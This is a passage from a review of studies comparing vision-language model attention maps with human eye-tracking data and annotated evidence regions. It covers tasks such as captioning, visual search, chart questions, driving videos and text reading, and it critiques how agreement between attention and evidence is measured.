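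Rank correlation does not measure how flat the maps are. An even spread would give each cell a weight of 0.0051. If a face gets 0.0053 and the wall behind it 0.0050, the face ranks above the wall, just as it would with weights of 0.5 and 0.0001. But an LSTM decoder receives the image only as a weighted sum over the cells, and when the weights are this close, the sum is nearly an average of the whole image. The maps rank the parts of the image somewhat as people do, but the model gives the face and the wall almost equal weight.

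Changing the score doesn't solve the problem. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other scores, and the LSTMs led on all of them. Pearson correlation and NSS rescale a map by its own spread, so a faint contrast counts as much as a strong one, and the two versions of AUROC they used depend only on the order of a map's values. The remaining score, histogram intersection, adds up the overlap between two maps that each sum to one. It is sensitive to flatness, but it can still favor a flat map, which always overlaps somewhat with gaze, over a map with a sharp peak in the wrong place, which may hardly overlap at all.

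Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps also do well because people have to explore a new photograph to find out what is worth mentioning, while a model receives every cell at once. A diffuse map gives some weight to the places where people only glanced. Consistent with this, blurring the maps raised every model's agreement with human gaze, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points. The LSTMs still had the highest agreement when each map had its best amount of blur, so smoothness is not their only advantage.

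The researchers also measured how much attention changed with the task by correlating each model's Social and Describe maps of the same photograph. People's average maps correlated at 0.66. The LSTM maps changed less (0.75 and 0.77), and the Transformer maps changed much more (0.34 and 0.35). The LSTMs are numerically closer to people here, although Christian and colleagues count the larger change in favour of the Transformers. The human figure comes from group averages, which remove individual differences, so two maps from a single person would probably be less alike. The LSTM maps are also flat, which is the stronger reason to doubt that their high correlations reflect human-like selection.

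The models' rankings by gaze did not carry over to brain activity either. Christian and colleagues used the same models' attention maps to predict brain scans of eight other people looking at photographs. The choice of encoder clearly affected how well the maps predicted the scans, but the choice of decoder had no overall effect. Unlike the captioning participants, these people kept their eyes on the centre of the picture and reported whether they had seen it before.

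### Molmo and Qwen3.5

Two much larger vision-language models, which the researchers did not train, show that a map can match gaze without being flat. Molmo 7B-D had a raw correlation of 0.234 in both tasks, about the same as the best LSTM model. It also kept more of its agreement after the centre control than any other model, and its maps were the most concentrated. Qwen3.5 9B had a raw correlation of 0.207 in the Social task and 0.163 in the Describe task.

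Each score comes from a single head, which the researchers chose separately for each task by its fit to gaze. They had 784 heads to choose from in Molmo and 128 in the usable layers of Qwen3.5. They chose heads using some photographs and scored them on others, so luck in the selection added at most 0.003 to the correlations. The result therefore shows that Molmo contains a head with gaze-like attention, but not that Molmo's attention as a whole resembles gaze or that this head has much influence on the caption.

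Molmo's maps also followed edges and fine detail. They had a rank correlation of 0.56 with a saliency model from 2007, which marks places where an image departs from the usual statistics of photographs. The saliency model has no information about the task, yet after the centre control it reached 60% of the human ceiling in the Social task and 72% in the Describe task. Some of Molmo's agreement with human gaze may arise because people and the chosen head both attend more to detailed parts of the picture.

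### Searching for an object

People's gaze varies widely while they write a caption, because a caption can mention many things. Visual search ties gaze more closely to a goal. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) used existing recordings of ten people who searched photographs for objects such as a clock or a sink, and of ten others who tried to memorize the same photographs for a test. About half of the 4,887 photographs contained the target. The two models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B, received instructions based on those given to the participants.

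To make a search map, Zhang measured the attention from the target's name in the prompt, such as "clock", to the visual tokens. Zhang then subtracted the attention from the rest of the prompt to the same tokens, which removes much of the attention unrelated to the target. Zhang averaged the result across heads, giving more weight to heads with concentrated attention, and set two corners known to be attention sinks to zero. Zhang made the free-viewing map the same way, using the word "remember" in place of the target's name.

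The table gives the Pearson correlation of each attention map with both kinds of gaze.

| Photographs | Attention map | Searchers' gaze | Free viewers' gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | Gemma, search | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Target present | Gemma, free viewing | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Target present | Qwen, search | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Target present | Qwen, free viewing | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Target absent | Gemma, search | 0.15 | 0.03 |
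| Target absent | Gemma, free viewing | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Target absent | Qwen, search | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Target absent | Qwen, free viewing | 0.29 | 0.42 |

Every map matched the gaze of people with the same goal better than that of people with the other goal. When the target was visible, Gemma's search map had a correlation of 0.63 with searchers' gaze and 0.07 with free viewers' gaze.

Zhang's 0.63 is not directly comparable with the captioning study's best correlation of 0.24. Christian and colleagues compared the model with one person at a time, and even two people's gaze correlates at only about 0.27 on that test. Zhang pooled the gaze of ten people into one map, which averages out individual differences in where they looked. Pearson correlation also tends to be high when two maps share a single strong peak, and Zhang smoothed both maps with the same filter. Zhang also chose the layers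 for their fit to gaze on 54 pilot photographs.

The task probably matters most. Each photograph contained only one object of the target kind and no people or animals, and searchers needed only two or three fixations, which mostly landed on the target. Their pooled gaze therefore forms roughly a single cluster on the target, and any map that locates the target will match it, much as it would match an annotated box.

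Photographs without the target remove that shortcut, because people can only look where a clock would plausibly hang. On these photographs, Gemma's correlation dropped to 0.15 and Qwen's to 0.21. An earlier model, trained on human gaze by other researchers, reached 0.54, compared with 0.68 when the target was present, so the gaze had more structure than the attention maps captured. Qwen's free-viewing map even matched the searchers' gaze better (0.29) than its search map did.

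Zhang read the search and free-viewing maps from different words and different layers of Qwen, so part of the difference between the maps may come from those choices rather than from the model's response to the instructions. The search map used layers 26 to 44. The free-viewing map used only layer 24, and no wider band of layers matched people's gaze in that task.

### Answering questions about charts

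In *ChartGaze*, Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025) recorded people's gaze as they answered questions about charts instead of photographs. This task differs from captioning, which has no single right answer, and from visual search, which only requires deciding whether an object is present. A chart question often depends on one small bar or legend entry, so a model gains little from attending to the whole chart.

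Thirty-two students answered yes-or-no questions about charts, such as whether a quantity had risen over some period, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The screen showed the question at the top left and the chart at the bottom centre, which encouraged people to read the question first and then stay on the chart. For each chart and question, the researchers added up the fixation time at each pixel, took logarithms so that long fixations would not dominate, and blurred the result. This gave 4,638 gaze maps on 1,620 charts.

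Salamatian and colleagues compared these gaze maps with attention maps from four vision-language models of 450 million to 8 billion parameters. They averaged each model's attention over all text tokens, all heads and the first 6 to 12 layers. The table gives the Pearson correlation with gaze and the accuracy before any training on the charts, after training on the answers alone, and after training on both the answers and the gaze maps.

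| Model | Correlation: before, answers, answers and gaze | Accuracy: before, answers, answers and gaze |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-450M | −0.08, −0.05, 0.39 | 46.6%, 62.6%, 63.8% |
| InternVL2-4B | −0.06, −0.03, 0.40 | 49.9%, 63.9%, 65.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | −0.05, −0.02, 0.42 | 50.9%, 65.4%, 67.9% |
| ChartGemma-3B | 0.10, 0.09, 0.44 | 52.4%, 72.5%, 72.7% |

Before training, the attention maps had almost no relation to where people looked. The models were also answering at about chance level, so this comparison can't show how a model attends when it answers well. Training on the answers raised accuracy by 14 to 20 points, but the correlations between average attention and gaze changed by at most 0.04. A few heads may still have changed, and Christian and colleagues' method of picking the best head might have found them.

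For the training on gaze, Salamatian and colleagues added a penalty to the usual objective. With $A_i$ as the model's attention at pixel $i$ and $G_i$ as human gaze, both normalised, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(G_i - A_i)^2}{1.1 - G_i}$$

The denominator is smallest where people looked most, so errors there are penalized most. This training raised the correlations to around 0.4. Compared with training on the answers alone, it raised accuracy by 2.56 points for InternVL2-8B, 1.54 for InternVL2-4B and 1.19 for TinyLLaVA. ChartGemma, which had already been trained on more than 120,000 charts, gained 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant.

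Further tests with TinyLLaVA suggest that gaze-like attention does not by itself improve answers. Three other penalties also made the attention maps more like human gaze, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.34, but accuracy was between 60.4% and 62.4%, no better than the 62.6% from training on answers alone. Applying the original penalty to all layers instead of the first ten gave an accuracy of 57.3%. A gain of one or two points is small compared with these differences between settings. The dataset has only a training and a validation split, so the researchers apparently chose the settings on the same questions they used to report the gains.

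Widening the blur on the gaze maps produced the same problem as the flat LSTM maps. When Salamatian and colleagues doubled the blur's width, the correlation after training rose from 0.39 to 0.49, but accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.5%. A broad human map is easier to match, and the model can do so by attending to much of the chart, including parts that don't help with the question.

The researchers also blacked out parts of the charts to see which ones InternVL2-8B needed. Blacking out the regions people had looked at lowered accuracy by 8.0 points for the gaze-trained version and 5.2 points for the version trained only on answers. Blacking out the other regions lowered it by 4.2 and 2.5 points. Both versions therefore depended more on the regions people had looked at, even though the answer-trained version's attention map was almost uncorrelated with gaze. Without those regions, the two versions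 were almost equally accurate (59.9% and 60.1%), which suggests that gaze training helped by improving how the model used them.

The benefit from gaze was smaller than what the models lost by training on such narrow material. InternVL2-8B scored 83.3% on ChartQA, a standard set of chart questions, before any of this training. It scored 77.3% after training on full-sentence versions of the answers, and 79.9% with gaze added.

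### Driving videos

In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) compared people and models on dashcam videos, where, unlike in a photograph or chart, the important object can appear within a second. They divided the last seconds of 100 videos, half of which ended in an accident, into overlapping two-second clips. Thirty licensed drivers watched each clip and predicted whether an accident was about to happen, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

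For three open-weight models, the researchers computed gradient attribution maps by multiplying each pixel's value by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that pixel. Because these maps are patchy, the researchers compared them with gaze by category instead of point by point. They divided each frame into seven categories, such as vehicles, people, road and sky, ranked the categories by attention per unit of area, and correlated each model's ranking with the human one.

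The agreement of InternVL-3, the best open-weight model, with human gaze stayed below the agreement between people at every stage of the videos. Prompts such as an instruction to pay special attention to the vehicle improved the open-weight models' predictions by about 7% but did not noticeably change InternVL-3's agreement with gaze. People's prediction scores rose from 0.46 in the earliest clips to 0.88 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while InternVL-3's scores without guidance rose from 0.43 to 0.56.

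Agreement was mostly unrelated to whether the predictions were right. Ryu and Wallraven split the videos by the model's accuracy under six combinations of guidance and video type, and found a significant difference in agreement in only one. That was prompt guidance on videos without an accident, where agreement was 0.48 for high-accuracy videos and 0.36 for low-accuracy ones. The seven categories are also coarse. Most driving scenes may produce a similar ranking, with vehicles near the top, so a model could agree fairly well with people while attending to the wrong car.

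*Seeing What Matters* (Ryu, Ju and Wallraven, 2025), an earlier experiment by the same group, used a virtual-reality scene in which a driver approaches a fork and trees suddenly block the safe road. As the crash came nearer, the models got better at predicting which way the driver would go, but their agreement with human attention fell to low levels or zero.

### Asking a model where people look

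Some studies prompt a model for the locations it would look at instead of examining its internals. Zhang's search study used both this method and attention weights, which allows a comparison on the same photographs. Zhang prompted each model to list the places it would examine, in order, and made a map from the first five points in each of 20 answers. For searches with no target present, Qwen's points had a correlation of 0.45 with human gaze, compared with 0.21 for its attention weights. For free viewing of photographs that contained a target, the correlations were 0.43 for Gemma's points and 0.13 for its attention weights.

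A model can therefore predict human gaze well even when the attention map that researchers extract from it barely resembles gaze. When the target was missing, Qwen's written reasoning often began with that conclusion and then listed places where such an object would usually be. This suggests that Qwen can predict gaze from knowledge about kitchens and offices, without searching the image as a person would. The order of its points also had almost no relation to the order in which people searched.

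*Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* uses prompting alone. Ten students looked at 33 pictures of streets, corridors and other scenes for ten seconds each, expecting to be asked which pictures they liked. GPT-4o predicted 20 to 25 points where people would look, and maps made from these points had an average correlation of 0.515 with the students' pooled gaze. With the same prompt, Gemini Pro reached 0.57 and Claude 0.43.

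The prompt gave the models part of the answer by telling them to give high weights to faces, people, vehicles, hazards and text, and to favour the centre slightly when nothing at the edges stood out. The study compares GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.81 with chance, but the central blob tested by Bylinskii and colleagues, which ignores image content, reached 0.78 on other photographs. The comparison is rough because the pictures and viewers differ, but it leaves unclear how much better GPT-4o predicts gaze than the simple assumption that people look near the middle.

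Similar errors are even weaker evidence, because they don't involve locations. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, asked 1,250 people and three Google models whether a display of up to 256 shapes contained a solid yellow square, or a yellow cube in the 3D version. Conditions that produced more errors in people tended to produce more in the models, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The researchers recorded neither gaze nor attention maps, so the shared difficulty may come from the displays. They propose comparing gaze directly with attention maps as a next step.

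Their results also suggest that people and models search differently. Adding blue circles to a display of yellow circles and blue squares made the task easier for people, who could ignore everything blue and check the fewer remaining yellow shapes. The same change made the task harder for the models. People also did better when the target was near the centre of the screen, where each trial began, while the models' errors hardly depended on its position.

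## Comparisons with regions annotated as evidence

Annotated evidence regions exclude the places people look while searching for the evidence, which gaze data includes. They are therefore a cleaner test of whether a model attended to the evidence, provided they mark it correctly. Datasets produce these regions in different ways, and software placed many of the boxes that later papers describe as human-annotated.

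### Outlines that justify an answer

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers an image, a question and the answer, and asked them to outline whatever most prominently justified that answer. Three workers marked each image. The dataset, VQA-X, contains 6,000 of these annotations.

Park and colleagues thought the earlier references included too much of the image. A person looking for the name of a restaurant may look at several other buildings first, and the VQA-HAT workers, who sharpened blurred photographs, also uncovered regions that didn't matter. The VQA-X outlines look tighter in the paper's examples, but the two datasets share too few images for a proper comparison.

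The workers knew the answer, so their outlines depend on it. For the question "Is this a healthy meal?", the evidence is a hot dog in one photograph, where the answer is "no", and vegetables in another, where the answer is "yes", although the question mentions neither.

Park and colleagues' model uses one attention map to predict an answer, then takes that answer as an input and computes a second map, which guides a written justification. They compared the second map with these outlines. Because the model computes this map after choosing its answer, even perfect agreement with the outlines would not show that the answer came from the outlined region.

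### Where the Visual-CoT boxes come from

Most current studies use a far larger dataset, *Visual CoT*, in which Shao, Zong and colleagues (2024) attached a box to each of 438,000 question-answer pairs from 12 existing datasets. They reused existing annotations where they could, and ran a text-recognition program, PaddleOCR, on images where the answer is written text.

| Source of the images | What the box surrounds | Origin of the box |
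|---|---|---|
| TextVQA, DocVQA, receipts, infographics and other images with text | Text that matches the answer | Text recognition |
| Flickr30k, Visual7W | The object in question | Existing object boxes |
| GQA, Open Images, VSR | The object relevant to the question | Existing object boxes |
| Birds-200-2011 | The bird | Existing object boxes |

A text box therefore marks where the answer is written. If the question asks for the total on a receipt, the box surrounds the amount but not necessarily the word "Total", which a reader needs to choose the right amount. If the same amount appears twice, text matching alone cannot determine which one is the evidence, although Shao and colleagues filter the boxes for relevance. Object boxes can also leave out needed context. For a question about the material of the desk to the left of a woman, the box covers the desk but not the woman, whom a reader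 needs to see to identify the desk.

Liu and colleagues describe their evidence regions as human-annotated, but the boxes in all four of their datasets (TextVQA, DocVQA, the SROIE receipts and InfographicsVQA) come from text recognition. The boxes may still be accurate, and a program could well locate a printed phone number more consistently than a paid annotator. But no person judged what was needed to answer these questions. *VG-CoT* (2026) builds its boxes without manual annotation, using an object detector and PaddleOCR.

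Shao and colleagues tested whether the boxes contain useful information by giving a model a crop of the image along with the full picture. ChatGPT graded the answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.443 without a crop, 0.453 with a random crop, 0.490 with a central one and 0.752 with a crop of the annotated box. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, the annotated box raised the score from 0.170 to 0.774.

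Some of that gain comes from magnification. The model received images at 224 by 224 pixels, too few to make most of the print on a page legible, and cropping enlarges the print. On the bird photographs, which have no small print, random crops scored 0.683 and the annotated boxes scored 0.577.

### Agreement depends on the layer

Liu and colleagues compared these boxes with attention in six models as each model began its answer. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the four datasets, for maps that combine different sets of layers. The last column uses the 10% of layers with the highest AUROC on 100 TextVQA examples.

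| Model | All layers | First half | Second half | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 0.759 | 0.682 | 0.780 | 0.836 |
| LLaVA 13B | 0.763 | 0.731 | 0.769 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.685 | 0.594 | 0.795 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.570 | 0.513 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.595 | 0.565 | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.618 | 0.554 | 0.681 | 0.812 |

For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, attention from the first half of the layers gives 0.594, the second half gives 0.795 and three selected layers give 0.852, all for the same answers to the same questions. Depending on which of these figures they looked at, a researcher could conclude that the model barely attends to the evidence or that it attends rather well.

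Selecting layers also changes the ranking of models. Averaged over all layers, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is the worst of the six and not far above chance. With selected layers it reaches 0.791, close to the others. A comparison of models that averages over all layers may mostly measure how many of each model's layers do something other than attend to the evidence.

Using the later layers is only a rough rule. The selected layers in LLaVA 13B are 13 to 16 of 40, all in the first half. In Qwen2.5-VL 32B they are 49 to 56 of 64, with one gap, and in the Gemma models good layers recur every few layers. The final layer alone, after some smoothing, scored 0.752 in Qwen2.5-VL 7B but 0.512, about chance, in Gemma 3 4B.

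Even an AUROC of 0.852 means that, on average, about 15% of the other patches rank above an evidence patch. On a scanned page of 1,000 patches, 10 of them evidence, that is about 150 patches. An attention map can therefore score well on AUROC and still make it hard to see exactly where the answer is on the page.

### Heads that find a described object

Individual attention heads can behave quite differently from their layer's average. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) searched ten models for heads that locate the object described by a phrase such as "the third banana from the right". They chose the heads without using any bounding boxes.

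They took 1,000 pairs of images and phrases from RefCOCO, a dataset of described objects, and measured each head's attention from the last token of the phrase. They set aside heads that gave little attention to the image as a whole. For the remaining heads, they marked every cell of the map with above-average attention, grouped the marked cells that touch, and computed the spatial entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

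where $p_i$ is the share of marked cells in group $i$. Ten marked cells in one solid cluster give an entropy of 0. A cluster of five and five scattered single cells give 1.5. For each image the researchers listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy, and they kept the three heads that made the list most often.

They compared the heads with annotated outlines only after selecting them. Heads selected more often also had attention maps that overlapped more with the described object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. Boxes drawn around the combined map of three heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B were correct for 87.2% of the phrases in one RefCOCO test, where a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the annotated box is at least half the area the two cover together. Shikra-13B, a model trained to output boxes, scored 87.8%.

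The result depends on how the heads are selected. Choosing heads only by their total attention to the image gave 23.9%, and choosing only by compactness gave 31.3%. Choosing the three best heads separately for each image gave 67.4%. On the related task of outlining the object, using five heads instead of three lowered the average score over the ten models from 67.1 to 58.9.

Neither criterion refers to the described object. A head that attended to the same corner of every picture would pass both, so the evidence that the chosen heads find objects comes from the check against the outlines. The task is easier than finding evidence, because the phrase describes what to look for. Kang and colleagues also tested harder instructions that require reasoning or world knowledge. On these, the three heads chosen from LLaVA-1.5-7B matched a model trained for the task (52.4 against 52.3 on the validation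 set).

Different selection rules pick out different heads. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau ranked the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention each gave to a comic panel when the question was about that panel. They compared this ranking with Kang and colleagues' localisation heads and a third published method. Only 13 heads appeared in the top 100 of all three.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) suggests that the heads such a ranking places high are probably those that read from the evidence region. The study identified heads for several steps of a different task and looked for them in the published gaze-head list. The list's top 100 included 23 of the 32 heads that read the relevant region. It included only 3 of the 18 heads involved in an earlier step, binding and querying, which is about as many as chance would give, and none of the 16 "language heads". Heads that choose the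 region to read, or that turn the result into words, can have quite different maps.

### Selecting by agreement and then reporting agreement

Liu and colleagues chose the layers whose attention agreed best with the boxes, then reported that agreement as a result. On the 100 examples used to choose them, the best layers would score above average by chance alone, and chance would raise the scores of the best three heads out of a thousand even more.

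Scoring the chosen layers on images that weren't used to choose them removes this luck. Liu and colleagues chose layers on TextVQA, so the other three datasets are a fair test of those layers.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, second half | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, selected | Gemma 3 4B, second half | Gemma 3 4B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 0.867 | 0.907 | 0.682 | 0.880 |
| DocVQA | 0.800 | 0.860 | 0.676 | 0.787 |
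| SROIE | 0.734 | 0.804 | 0.656 | 0.802 |
| InfographicsVQA | 0.780 | 0.839 | 0.623 | 0.730 |

The selected layers keep their advantage on the three new datasets. In Qwen, the advantage is slightly larger on these datasets (0.059 to 0.070) than on TextVQA (0.040). In Gemma, it falls from 0.198 on TextVQA to between 0.107 and 0.146, so some of the gain, but less than half, was specific to TextVQA.

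Testing on held-out images cannot show whether the answer depends more on the selected tenth of the layers than on the rest. Liu and colleagues also found high attention to the boxes even when the answers were wrong.

The four held-out datasets also share the same kind of label, a box around text that matches the answer, and the researchers measured attention just before the model wrote that answer. A layer that helps copy words from the image would score well on all four. It might do much worse on "Is this a healthy meal?", where the model has no text to copy. Testing the same layers against hand-drawn outlines like those in VQA-X would show how far the result extends.

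Researchers can avoid part of the circularity by selecting heads on a different criterion, such as compactness, which Kang and colleagues used. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal chose two heads for a training method because their attention to the objects in the model's reasoning correlated best with accuracy. This selection is circular in another way, since those two heads are not independent evidence that agreement goes with accuracy, but Berger and colleagues found a similar correlation on a second dataset.

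Gandikota and Bau chose their heads by where they attend, then tested whether those heads affect the model's answer. In new comic strips, they forced 100 of the heads to attend to a panel of the researchers' choice. The model's answer described that panel 83.1% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. This supports the selection more strongly than another agreement score would, because redirecting the heads could have left the answer unchanged.

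### Attention sinks

Some of the attention outside the box falls on attention sinks and has almost no effect on the answer. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers who described the localisation heads, reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B kept attending to the same few irrelevant patches whichever word it was processing. For a picture with a knife and a cup, the maps for "knife" and "cup" both highlighted the same spots in the background.

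They found that one can recognise these patches without the attention map. Inside the model, each token is a long list of numbers, and in a sink a few fixed positions of that list hold enormous values. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the positions are 1415 and 2533, and the marker that opens the text, a well-known sink in language models, has its extreme values in the same places. For a token $x$ of length $D$, the researchers compute

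$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in S} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k} x_k^2}}$$

where $S$ is the set of those positions, and call the token a sink if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20. The test does not refer to the question or to any annotated region, so removing sinks this way does not tilt the map towards the box by design.

Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from receiving anything from the visual sinks. Performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens lowered it considerably. The sinks also added much less to the text tokens than other patches did, when measured by what each token passes on as well as its attention weight. A raw attention map with a bright corner therefore exaggerates how much the model uses that corner.

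If attention on sinks does nothing useful, moving it elsewhere might improve a model's performance. Kang and colleagues took 60% of the attention that certain heads gave to sinks and redistributed it among the other visual tokens in proportion to the attention they already had. In the nine-patch kitchen example, this change would cut the corner sink's weight from 0.30 to 0.12 and raise the clock's share from 35% to 44%. The map's peak would move to the clock and its AUROC would rise from 0.86 to 1.00, but the other eight patches would keep their order, so the model would be attending more strongly to what it already preferred.

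Scores improved, though most of the gains were small. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, another set of questions about images. Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model, rose from 64.5 to 64.7 on GQA and from 65.4 to 67.7 on VizWiz. Giving the spare attention to text tokens instead cut LLaVA's accuracy from 84.8% to 70.0% on a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the image.

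These gains depended on which heads were changed. Kang and colleagues changed only heads that gave at least a fifth of their attention to the image and most of that to patches other than sinks. When they changed every head, the model could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks. They suspect that this damaged heads with functions unrelated to the image. The procedure also takes attention from sinks in the text, including the opening marker, while the blocking experiment did not change the text sinks. The text sinks may therefore matter to the model even though the visual ones seem not to.

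### Attention favours the border

Besides concentrating on individual sink tokens, attention also has a broader bias towards the edges of the image. Berger and colleagues measured this bias on 1,800 questions from Visual-CoT. They divided a region's share of image attention by its share of the patches, a ratio they call enrichment. A value of 1 means that the region gets as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly. The border ring is the outermost row of patches on all four sides.

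| | Border ring | Rest of the image | Highest single patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64, top left |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29, bottom left |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79, top right |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86, top right |
| Visual-CoT boxes | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87, away from the border |

The annotated boxes cover border patches about half as often as they would if spread evenly, while all four models give the border more attention than an even spread would. The excess is moderate. On a 13 by 13 grid, the border holds 28% of the patches, and an enrichment of 1.20 gives it 34% of the attention. Enrichment is much higher in the corners, but each corner is a single patch.

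The border ring probably contains many of the sinks. Kang and colleagues found that sinks lie mostly in the background, and the edges of a photograph are often background. Neither study checked whether the bright corners in these four models have the extreme values that identify a sink.

Opposite leanings like these can push agreement below chance. In the first half of Qwen2.5-VL 32B's layers, AUROC was 0.444 on receipts and 0.454 on infographics, so those layers ranked evidence patches below other patches more often than above them. Attention favouring the page margins is one possible cause, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

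The boxes tend to lie near the middle of the image, which has the opposite effect. As with gaze, a central blob would score above chance against them. Liu and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of a score like 0.659 for the second half of Gemma 3 4B reflects attention to evidence. The scores above 0.8 leave more room for an effect beyond central bias, but a baseline would be useful there too, especially for photographs.

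### What lies outside the box

For some questions, the contents of the annotated box are enough. Tao and colleagues used V*Bench, which asks about small objects in detailed pictures, and blacked out everything except the annotated targets without enlarging them. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 79.6% to 85.9%. The largest gain, from 79.0% to 88.2%, was on questions about the relative position of objects. The rest of the picture had been hindering the model, but the experiment does not separate the effect of removing distractions from the effect of showing the model where to look.

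*Watch Wider and Think Deeper* (2026) separates questions whose evidence fits in one box from those that need several. On GQA, LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 62.6% of the single-box questions and 52.6% of the others. A dataset with only one box per question must omit some of the evidence for questions that need several, and attention to the omitted evidence then lowers the model's score.

A model may also find the answer in a part of the image that the annotator did not mark. Asked what season it is, one person might outline the bare trees and another the winter coats. If the box covers the trees and the model attends to the coats, its agreement is low even though the coats are good evidence. AUROC treats every patch outside the box as equally wrong, whether it shows a coat or blank sky.

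Low agreement is therefore more informative for some questions than for others. If a receipt shows a phone number once, the model can read it only there. If no layer or head attends to that number and the answer is still right, most likely the model guessed correctly or the image encoder had already moved information about the digits into other tokens. When the question is whether a meal is healthy, attention to the fries instead of the hot dog may mean only that the model and the annotator used different evidence for the same answer.

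## Attention on the right region with a wrong answer

A model's attention map can cover the evidence even when its answer is wrong. Suppose a model's attention peaks on the kitchen clock, but it answers "ten past nine" instead of "ten past four". The attention map would look the same whether the model couldn't make out the hands, made them out but failed to use them, or fell back on a time that clocks in photographs often show.

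### Small text that the model finds but cannot read

Zhang and colleagues noticed the problem when they asked BLIP-2 to read the word "moma" in a picture and it answered "ama". The model had apparently found the word but misread it, and the right answer became more probable as the researchers cropped the picture more closely around the word.

They then studied this systematically on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They marked each answer's location by hand with a box and kept the 4,370 questions whose subject appears only once in the picture. They grouped these by how much of the picture the box covers: 773 questions with small answers (under 0.5%), 2,411 with medium ones (0.5 to 5%) and 1,186 with large ones (5% or more).

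LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.7% on the large answers and 39.4% on the small ones. The model shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches. A small answer therefore covers fewer than three patches, about the area of a square 24 pixels wide. A whole word in that space may be illegible.

Small text can also be hard to find, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models' attention reached it. They used relative attention, which is the attention map for the question divided by the map for a general description of the image. Their attention ratio divides the relative attention in the answer's box by the average for boxes of the same size. A ratio of 1 means the answer gets no more relative attention than an average box of that size.

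The ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers of all four models Zhang and colleagues examined (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5), and it was similarly high for right and wrong answers. They report no statistical test of the difference, so a modest one may exist.

A ratio above 1 also shows only that the answer's region gets more attention than the average box of the same size. Because relative attention is never negative, a ratio of 2 guarantees that no more than half of these boxes get as much attention as the answer's region, but the model could still attend more to some of them.

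Next, the researchers tested whether the models could read the text if it were larger. They cut out the smallest square around the annotated box, enlarged it to each model's full input size and gave it to that model along with the original picture.

| Model | Small answers: original, with crop | Medium answers: original, with crop | Large answers: original, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1%, 55.8% | 19.6%, 52.0% | 36.3%, 45.7% |
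| InstructBLIP | 21.8%, 69.6% | 30.6%, 61.6% | 45.3%, 53.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4%, 70.0% | 47.7%, 65.4% | 50.7%, 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4%, 70.4% | 65.1%, 75.5% | 68.6%, 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8%, 75.6% | 72.8%, 81.3% | 69.2%, 71.7% |

With the crop, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about small text rose from 39.4% to 70.0%. It then did better on small text than on large text, so the original difficulty came from the size of the text and not from some other feature of the questions.

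A crop around the answer also gives the model the location, so this gain alone doesn't show whether the model had trouble finding the text or reading it. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues instead chose the crop from the model's own relative attention map, sliding windows of several sizes over it and picking the one that stood out most from its surroundings. With these crops, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the whole of TextVQA rose from 47.8% to 55.2%. The gain was at most 1.6 points when an object detector or one of two other outside tools chose the crop. The model's attention therefore already contained the location, and indicated it more reliably than the tools did.

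These results suggest that LLaVA-1.5 often located the text but could not resolve it. LLaVA-NeXT, which takes in more pixels, gained less from the same kind of crop (3.5 points, compared with 7.4 for LLaVA-1.5), as expected if resolution is the problem.

The explanation is incomplete for both very small and large objects. On V*Bench, whose small objects can disappear when the model shrinks the picture, cropping by attention raised LLaVA-1.5's score only from 42.4% to 47.6%. The score reached 62.3% when the researchers computed the attention map separately on blocks of the picture, so objects below a certain size are hard for the model to find as well as to read. When the answer was large in the picture, LLaVA-1.5 still scored only 57.0% with the annotator's crop, so many of its errors have causes other than small size.

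### Highlighting the evidence without enlarging it

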